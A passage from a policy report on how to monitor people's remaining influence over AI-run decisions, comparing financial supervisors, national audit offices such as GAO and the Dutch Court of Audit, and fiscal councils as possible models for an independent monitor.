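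This result is sobering because financial supervisors have stronger data powers than almost any other candidate monitor and could have required every bank to answer. The board's members hesitated partly because of the cost and partly because they prefer rules that treat all technology alike. They also lacked common definitions. When banks buy a model and then modify it, some report it as a supplier's model and others as their own.

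The Financial Stability Board suggests two kinds of indicator. Direct indicators measure AI use itself, such as an inventory of a bank's AI uses sorted by importance. Proxy indicators give indirect signs of AI use, such as the number of AI patents a bank files or its advertisements for AI staff. Collecting proxies costs firms nothing, but a bank can file many patents without letting AI make any decisions.

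The indicators of adoption are the easy part. The board also proposes indicators for particular vulnerabilities, which its members find much harder to monitor:

| Vulnerability | One suggested indicator | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on suppliers | Number of critical AI services that depend on one supplier | Banks mostly judge for themselves what is critical |
| Markets moving together | Number of firms using each common model | No direct measure exists yet |
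| Cyberattacks | Number of AI-related attacks on the financial sector | General incident reports do not always single out AI |
| Poor models and governance | Degree of automated decision-making | A language model's answers are harder to check than a numerical forecast |
| Fraud and disinformation | Customer complaints linked to AI fraud | Victims may not know that AI was involved |

Markets could move together if many investors rely on similar models. If forty funds use the same model to decide whether to sell a bond, and its output leads them all to sell, the price will fall faster than if forty analysts had disagreed. The board has so far found little evidence that this affects markets, but it recommends counting each model's users because the problem depends on investors sharing models.

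Of these indicators, the degree of automated decision-making comes closest to measuring human influence. The Financial Stability Board suggests tracking how far firms keep people involved in decisions and how much autonomy AI has in trading and lending. But it wants these figures because unsupervised models may make mistakes or all react in the same way. It would have little concern about a lender whose AI rejected applicants accurately with nobody checking. The board also leaves out AI's longer-term effects on market structure and the wider economy, because their implications for financial stability are unclear.

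Members have made the most progress on supplier dependence, which the board examines in a case study of generative AI. It divides the supply chain into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and applications. A bank may deal only with the company that sells the application and still depend on every layer beneath it. A few large technology companies operate in several layers, which makes their services convenient and harder to leave. Open-weight models reduce this dependence because a bank can run them on its own computers.

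When financial firms in Britain named their suppliers of AI models in 2024, the top three accounted for 44% of the mentions, up from 18% two years earlier. The Financial Stability Board does not treat such concentration as dangerous in itself, so it also considers how badly a service's failure would damage a firm's essential operations (criticality) and whether the firm could switch to another service (substitutability). Few authorities had assessed criticality, and the board found little evidence that any had studied substitutability in depth.

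### A bank with three AI services

An invented bank shows how the three concepts work together. It buys three AI services from three different suppliers:

| Service | Model underneath | Effect of a one-day failure | Time to switch models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening card payments for fraud | X | The bank must block payments or let fraud through | 9 months |
| Deciding personal loans | X | 2,000 applicants wait | 2 weeks |
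| Drafting replies to complaints | Y | Replies go out late | 1 week |

Fraud screening is critical because the bank's cards would not work without it, and customers would soon leave. The loan service probably isn't critical, since the bank could stop making new loans for several days without endangering itself.

The bank buys three services from three suppliers, but two of those services run on model X, so the bank is less diversified than its contracts suggest. Other banks may depend on model X too. Suppose the country has five large banks, each with 12% of the sector's assets, and fifteen small ones that share the other 40% equally. If critical services at four large banks and three small ones run on model X, it supports 35% of the banks, which hold 56% of the assets. For this reason, the board suggests tracking the share of assets as well as the number of firms.

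The two services that use model X differ in substitutability, meaning how easily the bank could switch to another model. Switching would take nine months for fraud screening, so a long failure of model X would be very serious there. It would take two weeks for loan decisions, because several rival models make them equally well. A supervisor would therefore concentrate on fraud screening and worry little about loan decisions.

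A monitor of human influence would look at the loans first. Before the bank bought the software, its 80 loan officers each decided 25 applications a day, enough to handle all 2,000 it received. It now has twelve officers, who could decide 300 a day. If the model failed and the bank took ten working days to replace it, 20,000 people would apply, the officers would decide 3,000 cases and 17,000 people would wait. Once another model took over, the officers would again decide hardly any loans.

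The usual measures of substitutability count rival AI services, so they improve as more services enter the market, even if the bank loses all ability to manage without AI. A monitor could also report the share of a normal day's decisions that current staff could make unaided. For this bank, that share was 100% before the software arrived and is now 15%. Measures of criticality would need a similar change, because a service that is unimportant to the bank's survival can be very important to a family that needs a loan.

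### Supplier registers and critical third parties

Supervisors can identify the AI model behind a service only if someone has recorded it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for computing services and to mark which of them support critical or important functions. For those functions, the register must also cover the important subcontractors. It also records how hard it would be for the firm to bring the service back in-house. That entry is close to a measure of whether people could take over the work again, although a bank could answer "easy" because its own software, not its staff, could do the work.

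Supervisors combined the registers to find the suppliers that many firms depend on, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. In November 2025 the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities designated 19 suppliers as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, but that there is no timetable.

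A designated supplier must give its overseer information and admit inspectors, and can face daily penalties if it refuses. The overseer can then make recommendations. The supplier has 60 days to accept them or explain why it won't, and the overseer can publicize a failure to respond. A form of comply or explain can therefore apply to a private technology company, even one with its headquarters abroad. However, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that European regulators' power over cloud providers could still be limited in practice, although the list of designated suppliers includes some EU subsidiaries.

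Britain has a similar regime for suppliers it calls critical third parties. The Treasury decides which ones to designate, usually on the regulators' recommendation, and each designation is public because it takes the form of a regulation, according to HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024). The Bank of England and the two regulators then jointly oversee the supplier. They can gather information and assess how well its services would withstand disruption, according to the FCA's *Critical third parties*.

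The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). None of the nine is a specialist AI developer. Google and Microsoft also supply AI, but oversight covers only particular services on which the financial system depends, so designating their cloud businesses does not bring all their AI products under supervision.

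The Treasury expects the list of critical suppliers to stay short. A short list makes sense for preventing a financial crisis, because the failure of a minor supplier will not cause one, but it would be poorly suited to monitoring human influence. If fifty small companies each sold loan software to a different bank, none of them would qualify as critical, even if people no longer decided loans at any bank.

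Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports that the regulators are also consulting, until 19 January 2027, on who should pay for the oversight. Charging suppliers would protect the work from cuts in public spending. A monitor of human influence could use the same arrangement if the law fixed the charge, so that no supplier could bargain over it.

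### Stress tests and real outages

Supervisors can test whether a bank would survive a crisis before one happens. In a stress test, the Bank of England invents a severe recession, in which house prices might fall by a quarter, and requires the largest banks to calculate their losses. A bank that would run too low on capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, has to strengthen itself in advance.

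No equivalent stress test exists yet for AI. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* says the risks are likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms deploy more advanced AI. According to UK Finance, the industry's trade body, the Bank is considering AI scenarios for its cyber and operational tests in which many firms are disrupted at once and have very little time to respond.

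A test of human influence could be simpler than a financial one. The invented bank could switch off its loan software for a day, then count how many applications its staff decided and how many of those decisions held up on review. A bank with twelve loan officers would fail badly, however much capital it had.

Accidental outages can also serve as tests of how much people rely on AI. The Financial Stability Board cites a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in stock market trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. This method doesn't require asking investors whether they use AI. A health service could similarly measure how outages of its AI software affect waiting times. The effect should grow from year to year if staff are losing the ability to work without the software.

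### The warning of November 2026

On 26 November 2026 the Bank of England warned about the borrowing that pays for AI. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds that year, over twice as much as the year before and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. In the Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Financial Policy Committee described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chip maker's products, so if one gets into trouble, the other does too.

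The committee has tools that the Bank lacked in 2006. It could make British banks hold more capital generally, or recommend that regulators require more capital against loans to AI companies, and the regulators would have to comply or explain why not. But nobody has to respond to a warning unless the committee also chooses to use one of its powers.

The Bank also cannot tell an American company to borrow less, and it does not supervise the bond investors around the world who provide much of the lending. Radar Digital's *BoE warns about AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements* (2026) reports that even as the Bank warned about AI debt, it announced lower capital requirements for British banks, which could allow them to lend £175 billion more.

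The two decisions are compatible, because the Bank considers British banks resilient, and if the danger lies mainly in bond markets, restricting bank lending would cost the economy something and might not help much. But they also show how a body with several aims has to weigh its own warnings against economic growth. A monitor of human influence that also had to promote AI would face the same choice more often, because each new use of AI tends to save money immediately, while the loss of influence is gradual and uncertain.

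The committee also mentioned the recent incidents with AI agents, which it treated as a growing cyber and operational threat to financial stability. It was concerned that firms share the same technologies and suppliers. Its task does not include assessing whether people still make the decisions at those firms.

### Hospitals, power grids and ministries

Finance is easier to monitor than human influence because money is a common unit. A loan appears as an asset in the bank's accounts and as a debt in the borrower's, so supervisors can check one record against the other. They can also add up the exposures of every bank. There is no common unit for adding the influence of nurses who correct 1% of an AI's rankings at a hospital to that of staff who could decide 15% of a bank's loans.

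Financial crises also have identifiable dates, so economists can look back at dozens of them and see which indicators rose beforehand. They found, for example, that lending often grew much faster than the economy, and regulators now use this as one guide to how much capital banks should hold. There is no such history for human influence over AI-run systems. Without a crisis, it is also harder to win political support for a strong monitor. Parliament strengthened the Bank after voters had paid for a disaster, and a slow loss of influence might never create that opportunity.

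Banks usually give information promptly to an authority that can withdraw their licence. Hospitals and electricity companies also need permission to operate in many countries, so their regulators could demand a register like DORA's. Recruitment agencies and news sites usually don't need permission, so a monitor would need new powers over them.

The register is the easiest tool to transfer. If the 200 hospitals in the earlier example had to list the model underneath each triage product they used, a regulator would see at once that they all depended on the same one. The register should also state how many decisions the software makes and how many staff could make them without it. DORA does not require these figures because its purpose is to keep services running.

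Stress tests would have to differ between sectors. A hospital cannot safely switch off its triage software on a busy night, but nurses could rank patients themselves for one shift while the software ran unseen in the background, and doctors could compare the two rankings. Grid operators can rehearse on a simulator without cutting anyone's electricity. Their test should cover the decisions that people used to make, such as which power stations to run the next day or which districts to disconnect in a shortage, because some grid equipment has for decades reacted to changes in supply within seconds, far faster than a person could. A benefits office could have its staff re-decide a sample of closed cases without seeing the software's answers.

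Capital requirements transfer less well. The nearest equivalent is a reserve of trained people, and a regulator could require a bank or hospital to keep enough of them to make, say, 30% of its usual decisions. But nobody has evidence that 30% is a better requirement than 10% or 60%. Staff who never do the work would also lose their skills, whereas capital that has gone unused for years can still absorb losses in a crisis. Emergency lending has no equivalent. A central bank can create money within hours, but a health service that has run out of nurses who can triage patients needs years to train more, so a monitor would have to warn of problems much earlier than a central bank does.

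Comply or explain could work for hospitals and power companies if a monitor made recommendations to their regulators, as the Financial Policy Committee does in finance. It is hardest to apply to public administration, because a ministry needs no licence and often writes the rules it has to follow. If a benefits office let software decide its claims, the monitor's recommendation would go to the minister who bought the software, and only a body that answers to parliament could check whether the minister's explanation was true.

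## National audit offices and government use of AI

Nearly every country has a supreme audit institution, the national body that checks the government's accounts and examines how ministries spend public money. Most of these bodies report to parliament, so a minister who lets software decide benefit claims can expect someone to check the reasons. Auditors are the strongest candidates so far for monitoring the state's own use of AI because they have a legal right to see government files. An auditor can compare what a benefits office declared with its contracts and case files, whereas the Census Bureau has to rely on what a firm enters in a form.

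Governments also find it hard to dismiss an auditor. The head of Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) is an officer of the House of Commons, according to NAO's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), and serves a single ten-year term. Only Congress can remove the head of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), whose term lasts fifteen years. Members of the Netherlands Court of Audit serve until they reach retirement age. The offices' budgets are less secure. In 2025 a US House committee proposed cutting GAO's budget by about half, though Congress did not adopt the cut.

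### Nine Dutch algorithms and 433 AI systems

The Netherlands had a painful reason to audit algorithms early. Its tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because a risk-scoring system treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The estimated cost of compensating the families and correcting the errors is now €11.6 billion, according to Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2026). (Algemene Rekenkamer is the Court of Audit's Dutch name.)

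Eleven days after the resignation, the Netherlands Court of Audit published a framework for auditing algorithms. It covers the model and its data, privacy, IT security, responsibility for the algorithm, and ethics, including the "human dimension". The Court's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) concluded that officials designed algorithms around the government's interests and gave citizens' interests less weight. It said citizens should know where to ask questions and lodge objections. Checking whether they do is close to a test of human influence, since an objection is often a citizen's only way to change a decision.

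The Netherlands Court of Audit then applied the framework to nine algorithms and found that six failed to meet basic requirements (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). Some of the nine only supported officials, for example by finding the right address for a traffic fine, while others made part of the decision, as in awarding housing benefit. The audit also included a case in which people took a task back from software. After one agency stopped using its algorithm for assessing applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

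In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations to list every AI system they were using or had used. All of them replied, and the Court interviewed eleven in depth. Its report *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counts 433 systems, of which 167 were experiments and 141 had ended. The organisations were using 120 at the time, according to the Court's Dutch-language *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*. For 35% of the systems in use, they did not know whether the system worked as hoped, and they had not assessed the risks of more than half of all the systems they reported.

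Only 5% of the 433 systems, or about 22, appeared in the government's public Algorithm Register. This is a slightly unfair measure of the register, because the 433 include experiments and discontinued systems. But even if all 22 were among the 120 systems in use, the register would still have omitted more than four out of five of those in use.

The count relied on what organisations reported about themselves, and the Court noticed that they had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. The count also left out officials' casual use of ChatGPT and all military and intelligence systems, according to NL Times' *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems* (2024). CTIVD, a separate body that oversees the intelligence services, found in September 2026 that they were developing and using AI faster than they were putting safeguards and staff training in place (*Gebruik van AI neemt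 toe, beheersing en grip blijven achter*, 2026).

The Court still audits individual algorithms. Its May 2026 reports cover iTrechter, which the police use, and an algorithm that helps Customs check whether goods passing through the country could have military uses. The Court asked for improvements to the Customs algorithm. It also found that nobody could properly establish how far the checks prevented misuse of the goods abroad, and it rated the export control policy "moderate".

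### What American agencies leave out

US law requires federal agencies to publish a list of their AI use cases every year. In its first government-wide review, in December 2023, GAO found that only five of twenty agencies had provided comprehensive information. The other fifteen had gaps or errors in their data, and two of them had listed systems that turned out not to be AI. Agencies' reported use of AI more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026).

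The most detailed recent audit concerns the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. In March 2026 GAO reported that the IRS's internal inventory had grown from 10 AI use cases in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. The public list is shorter because agencies may withhold sensitive systems, some research and common commercial products. In December 2024 it included 49 use cases while the internal inventory held 107, so a university or newspaper relying on the public list would have missed more than half.

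The auditors checked each internal entry against the rules and found at least one problem in 62 of the 126. More than a quarter had no explanation of how the AI was supposed to help the agency. Nearly a tenth lacked basic information about the system's status, such as whether it was already in operation.

GAO also read documents and questioned officials to find AI that was missing from the inventory. It found that criminal investigators used several AI tools to gather online information for building cases. Those officials had not realised that the rules covered tools they obtained from contractors. In another case, the IRS did not know that ID.me, a company that verifies taxpayers' identities, was using AI. The agency had thousands of contract documents that nobody had searched for AI.

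These omissions had ordinary causes, and staff cuts made them worse. The team that maintained the inventory lost over three-quarters of its staff in early 2025 and suspended its quality reviews. An agency may therefore lose track of its AI systems just as it starts to depend on them more.

Smaller agencies can miss the requirement for years. In May 2026 GAO reported that the Small Business Administration had published its first inventory only that March, though the requirement dates from 2020. Officials could not explain the delay, partly because the staff responsible had left.

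Even a complete inventory would share the main weakness of the adoption surveys, because it would count systems rather than decisions. A chatbot that answers a million taxpayers would get one entry, the same as a tool that summarises staff meetings. The IRS's thirteen chatbots and voice bots handled over 5 million sessions in the 2024 tax filing season and nearly 25 million in 2025.

### An algorithm that chooses whom to audit

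Auditors can find out details about who decides how an AI system is used, as they did at the IRS. The agency built a system to help select tax returns for research audits. Two other divisions later began using it to choose taxpayers they suspected of underpaying, but the inventory still had a single entry for all three uses.

GAO wanted the IRS to make a separate entry for each of the three uses. An error in a research sample mainly distorts a statistic, whereas an error in an enforcement list can lead to an audit of an innocent person. Separate entries would make the IRS record when each use began, its risks and whether it counted as "high-impact", a category that requires extra safeguards. The IRS disagreed, arguing that all three uses had a similar goal. GAO has the better argument, because new uses can give a system power over people even if its software doesn't change.

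In most of the IRS's compliance systems, AI produces a risk score or a recommendation, and an official decides whether to pursue the case, so the official can overrule the AI. The audit's three questions covered (1) how the IRS uses AI and how staff cuts might affect that use, (2) the quality of the inventory, and (3) the management of AI investments, but not how often officials overrule the AI.

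Auditors could use their existing methods to check how much officials review an AI system's recommendations. Financial auditors routinely draw a sample of payments and check the paperwork behind each one. They could draw 400 AI-scored tax returns in the same way and record how long an official spent on each and whether the official departed from the recommendation. If officials overruled 5% of the recommendations, the standard error would be about one percentage point, small enough to detect a fall from 12% to 5% over several years.

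GAO could plant mistakes to find out whether a low rate meant good software or careless checking. It has used fictitious applicants before, to test whether government health insurance marketplaces catch false information. It could put 100 invented returns into the queue, each with a high risk score that the return plainly contradicts. If officials sent 90 of them on for audit, that would show they had formal authority over the software but very little actual influence. No real taxpayer would be harmed, though a few senior IRS staff would need to know about the test so that they could remove the returns afterwards.

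### The National Audit Office as critic and adviser

Britain's National Audit Office surveyed 89 government bodies in 2023. Of those that replied, 37% said they had deployed AI, and they reported 74 use cases in operation. Those figures are now old, and the office's newer publications are mainly about how to use AI well.

NAO's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), published in May, is for audit and risk committees in public bodies. It covers planning, deployment and expansion, so a committee can ask who will check the software before the public body buys it. In August, NAO (2026) called "informing trust" in public services' use of AI central to its future role. NAO plans to support well-managed innovation, challenge poor value for money and help public bodies use AI safely, ethically and transparently.

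Advice of this kind can prevent mistakes that an audit would only discover later. But an auditor who has recommended a way of overseeing AI may be reluctant to conclude that it doesn't work. Value-for-money audits can also miss a loss of human influence, since software that replaces forty caseworkers and makes fewer errors is excellent value. To account for that loss, the auditor would have to treat losing the caseworkers' judgement as a cost, which no accounting standard requires.

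### Estimating AI use from public documents

Outsiders can check some of what governments declare without seeing any files. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, looked for signs of AI writing in 3,068 documents from four American and six Chinese government-related sources. They compared documents from 2024, 2025 and early 2026 with documents from 2021, before chatbots were widely available. They used Pangram, a commercial detector that splits each document into passages, classifies each one and estimates what fraction of the document AI wrote. They then averaged these fractions for each source and year.

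| Source | Documents from 2026 | Average AI share, 2021 | Average AI share, 2026 | 95% interval, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily*, Chinese army newspaper | 100 | 0% | 14% | 9–21% |
| China's internet regulator | 100 | 1% | 13% | 7–19% |
| China's science ministry | 42 | 0% | 11% | 2–21% |
| *Military Review*, US Army journal | 35 | 0% | 10% | 4–17% |
| DARPA, US defence research agency | 13 | 0% | 8% | 0–20% |
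| White House science office | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0–0% |

The increase was statistically significant for the first four sources. The four sources not shown, including the US government's official journal, averaged 1% or less. An average of 10% could mean that AI wrote a tenth of every article or all of one article in ten.

The 2021 figures are the study's main check on false alarms. Hardly anyone could have used a chatbot then, so anything the detector, Pangram, flagged was probably human writing. It flagged at most 1%, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the 13% or 14% in 2026. But the 2021 documents can't be used to measure how much AI writing Pangram misses, and people can evade detection by rewording the text. There is also limited independent evidence that Pangram works well in Chinese. The company that makes Pangram helped fund the study, which is a reason to repeat it with another detector.

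The 0% estimate for the White House science office is very weak evidence because it is based on only five releases. If AI had written one in ten of the office's releases, a sample of five would still include no AI-written releases about 59% of the time. The interval of 0–0% looks precise only because the method estimates uncertainty by repeatedly sampling from the same five documents, all of which scored zero.

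Atkinson and O'Bryan see the method as a complement to inventories, especially where the law does not require an inventory. The Department of Defense, for example, is exempt, but *Military Review* showed a clear rise. But its contributors are mostly officers and researchers writing under their own names, so the rise may reflect their habits more than the Army's policy.

An audit office could run the same test each month on every ministry's publications. If a ministry says it uses no AI for drafting, but the AI share of its decision letters rises from 0% to 15% in a year, the auditors could ask for its software contracts and usage logs, which outside researchers cannot demand. Atkinson and O'Bryan likewise want the scores to guide closer investigation, and warn against confident claims about single documents. The test would miss software that refuses a benefit claim and sends a standard letter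 that a person wrote in 2015.

### Whether anyone acts on an audit

By law, the head of an American agency must tell Congress within 180 days what the agency is doing about each GAO recommendation. GAO then publicly tracks each recommendation until it is satisfied with the response. In recent years, agencies have implemented about 70% to 77% of GAO's recommendations within four years. The IRS accepted all eight recommendations from the March audit. It had already begun adding ID.me's AI to its inventory after an earlier recommendation in June 2025.

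In Britain, the Public Accounts Committee of the House of Commons applies this pressure by questioning senior officials about NAO reports and making its own recommendations. By convention, the government replies within about two months, accepting or rejecting each recommendation with reasons. This is a form of comply or explain, but the committee is unusually well informed because it can ask the auditors whether the reply is true. In March 2025 the committee complained that the government's public register of algorithms had only 33 records, fewer than half the number of AI uses the NAO had counted more than a year earlier.

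The Dutch count of AI systems also eventually led to an admission from the government. On 8 November 2024, three weeks after the Court's report, the government answered questions from parliament's digital affairs committee (Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024)). When a later question asked why the register held only 5% of the systems, the government replied that not every system had to be in it (Tweede Kamer (2025)). By August 2025 the cabinet had conceded that progress on registration was still insufficient, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI- en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025).

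The Court also checks every year whether ministries have fixed the faults it found. The finance ministry began 2025 with seven faults and fixed two, while the auditors found three new ones. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (2026) describes a worse case in criminal justice. The Court has published 39 reports on problems in that system since 2012, and cases still take too long. Parliament had made improvement a condition of approving the minister's 2024 accounts. He did not fully meet it, so the Court upgraded the fault to "serious". The Court can't force a minister to act, and parliament seldom wants to remove one over case backlogs.

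### Where auditors fall short

An audit's findings can be out of date by the time it is published. GAO worked on the IRS audit from April 2024 to March 2026, and most of its figures come from June 2025. In those two years the IRS changed its AI policy more than once and lost many of the people who ran its systems. Auditors can best address this problem by publishing standards in advance, as the Dutch did in 2021 and the NAO did in 2026, so that officials can apply them before an audit. Annual follow-up also helps, but only with faults the auditors have already found.

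Audits of single algorithms are also slow. At nine a year, the Dutch Court would need over thirteen years to examine the 120 systems in use in 2024, and ministries would have replaced most of them by then. Counting all systems is faster but reveals less about each one. Combining the two methods would work better if each ministry reported every year how many decisions its software made and how many of those its staff overruled, and auditors verified a random sample.

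Auditors seldom question policy. British law bars the National Audit Office from questioning the merits of a policy's objectives, so it could criticise a benefits office for buying bad software but not a government for deciding to use software to judge claims. This restraint is part of why ministers of all parties tolerate auditors. Auditors can still examine whether a policy works, as the Dutch did with export controls. If a minister has promised that a person will review every refusal, they can also check whether this happens.

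National audit offices mostly cannot examine how private companies use AI. They can sometimes audit a contractor that receives public money, which is how ID.me's AI came to GAO's attention. But they have no right to see the files of a bank that lets a model refuse mortgages, or a supermarket that lets one set its staff's hours, because those companies are spending their own money.

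## Fiscal councils as a model for an independent AI monitor

A fiscal council is a small, independent body that examines what a government plans to do, whereas auditors mostly examine what it has already done. The council forecasts the public finances, or checks the government's own forecasts, before parliament votes on a budget. *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) counts 54 councils at the end of 2024, more than twice as many as in 2010.

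### Costs that arrive after the election

A finance minister who cuts taxes before an election gets the credit at once, but later governments have to repay the debt. The Parliamentary Budget Office of Georgia's *International Regulatory Framework* gives three reasons why governments overspend: politicians want to be re-elected, many groups compete for the same revenue, and voters don't fully understand the limits on public spending. An optimistic forecast hides the problem. If a tax cut is affordable when the economy grows by 3% a year but not when it grows by 1.5%, the minister has a motive to forecast 3%. *The OBR* (Curtice, Smith and Stone, 2026) notes that observers suspected the British Treasury of adjusting its forecasts to fit the result it wanted.

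People could lose influence over AI-run systems in a similar way. A minister who lets software decide benefit claims saves on salaries this year, but if nobody in the office can judge a claim by 2035, a later minister will have to deal with it. The resemblance is incomplete because governments publish forecasts of deficits but not of human influence. Economists have therefore been able to measure how optimistic governments are about deficits, but nobody has shown that governments overstate human influence.

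A fiscal council can help even if it has no power over the budget. *Fiscal Councils*, a theoretical paper, models a council that helps voters tell good fiscal policy from bad, which gives the government more reason to choose good policy.

### The British and American budget offices

Britain set up the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in 2010 and gave it a legal basis in the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011*. The OBR's main duty is to examine and report on the sustainability of the public finances. Twice a year it produces the government's official five-year forecasts, which only two other councils in the OECD do. It also judges whether the government is on course to meet the fiscal rules the government has chosen, such as balancing the budget for day-to-day spending.

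The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) works for Congress, which created it in 1974 during a dispute with President Nixon over who controlled spending. It estimates the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves, so members usually have an estimate before they vote.

| | OBR | CBO |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Three members, with five-year terms | One director, with a four-year term |
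| Appointment | The chancellor (finance minister) nominates, and a committee of MPs must consent | The leaders of the House and Senate appoint |
| Dismissal | The same committee must consent | Either chamber can remove the director by resolution |
| Budget | Comes out of the Treasury's budget | Congress votes on it every year |
| Legal right to information | From ministers and departments | From federal departments and agencies |
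| Policy advice | None, and no analysis of alternatives | No recommendations, but it compares options |

The president dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but he can't dismiss the director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). Congress can, and it also controls the office's budget. In 2017 the CBO estimated that Republican health bills would leave over 20 million more people without insurance, and some House Republicans proposed abolishing the division that produces its cost estimates. The House voted the proposal down.

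The OBR's weak point is its budget, which it has to negotiate with the ministry whose plans it assesses. A minister told Parliament that this budget had risen by 45% since 2021–22, according to Westminster Brief's *OBR*. But Curtice and colleagues note that the Belgian council has about twice the OBR's staff and the Dutch council about three times, and these are the only other councils that produce official forecasts.

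The OBR's right to information includes a right to explanations from officials. This matters because a department can hand over a spreadsheet without revealing how it arrived at the numbers. But, like most auditors' powers, the right does not extend to private companies.

Neither the OBR nor the CBO recommends policies. The OBR is not allowed to assess alternative policies, whereas the CBO publishes long lists of options and estimates how each would affect the budget. The CBO's approach would suit an AI monitor better, because a parliament that learns only what the minister's plan would do can't tell whether a better one exists. Not recommending policies helps an office win trust, but slowly. According to *Independent Fiscal Institutions* (Kopits 2011), the CBO earned its reputation for impartiality only after it had criticized a Democratic administration as much as a Republican one.

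In September 2022 the British chancellor announced large tax cuts without a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). Investors sold government bonds, and the government soon dropped most of the cuts. Since 2024 the law has required an independent OBR assessment of any fiscally significant measure the government announces.

### The European duty to comply or explain

Since the debt crisis of the early 2010s, EU law has required member states to have independent bodies, known as fiscal councils, that monitor their fiscal rules. A directive adopted in 2024 requires governments to follow their councils' assessments or publicly explain within two months why they won't. Financial regulators work under similar rules, but a fiscal council addresses its assessments to a finance ministry, which is far more powerful than the council.

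In *Independent Fiscal Councils* (2018), Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues looked at countries that already had such a duty and called the experience mixed. Alonso and colleagues warn that a council may have little effect on a budget if its role is limited to consultation or "comply or explain".

### Whether councils work

Beetsma and colleagues tested the effects of fiscal councils in 27 EU countries, using budget forecasts that governments have submitted to the EU since 1999. They compared 100 yearly forecasts from countries that had a council with 252 from countries that didn't. The forecasts made without a council were more optimistic by about 0.7% of GDP.

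That simple comparison could mislead, because countries with councils may have been more careful all along. The researchers therefore compared each country with itself, before and after it had a council, and allowed for shocks that hit every country in the same year:

| Outcome | Estimated difference with a council | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism about economic growth | 0.3 percentage points lower | No |
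| Optimism about the budget balance | 0.7% of GDP lower | No |
| Error in the budget forecast, in either direction | 1.1% of GDP smaller | Only at the 10% level |
| Budget result compared with the fiscal rule's limit | 1.1% of GDP better | Only at the 10% level |

The last two effects are large. A country that would have run a deficit of 4% of GDP under a 3% limit would instead run one of about 2.9%. But the evidence is weak, since significance at the 10% level means chance alone could produce an association this strong up to one time in ten. The improvement in compliance was no longer significant after accounting for errors in the budget forecasts, which suggests that councils improve compliance mainly by making forecasts more realistic.

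It is also hard to show that the councils caused the improvement. Comparing a country with itself over time controls for its permanent traits, but not for changes in voters' mood. Suppose a debt crisis frightens voters into electing a cautious government, which creates a council and also writes careful budgets. The council would then appear to have caused an improvement that came from the voters' caution. Kopits similarly writes that a council may simply express a commitment that a government and its voters already have.

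The EU provides a possible way around this problem because it pushed many governments into creating councils they had not asked for. If these councils worked as well as those that governments chose to create, the governments' prudence would be a less likely explanation. Beetsma and colleagues tried to compare the two groups but had too few countries for a reliable answer.

Curtice and colleagues give a much more favorable figure, estimating that Britain's arrangements save £37–55 billion a year in interest. They take findings that fiscal rules with an independent monitor cut borrowing costs by 1.2–1.8 percentage points, and apply that reduction to the whole national debt. The estimate doesn't separate the council's effect from that of the rules.

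Governments still often break their fiscal rules. Alonso and colleagues find that countries exceeded their deficit limits 47% of the time between 2004 and 2024, and their debt limits 44% of the time. These figures don't show that councils fail, because fewer than half of the countries with fiscal rules have a council, but they do show that a numerical limit achieves little by itself.

### Hungary's council after 2010

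Hungary's parliament created a Fiscal Council in November 2008, during a financial rescue by the International Monetary Fund and the EU. On paper, it had better protection than the OBR. Parliament unanimously elected its three members to non-renewable nine-year terms, and public bodies had two weeks to supply any data the council requested. Its staff once checked about 300 proposed budget amendments in three days and found that most broke a rule against measures that add to the deficit.

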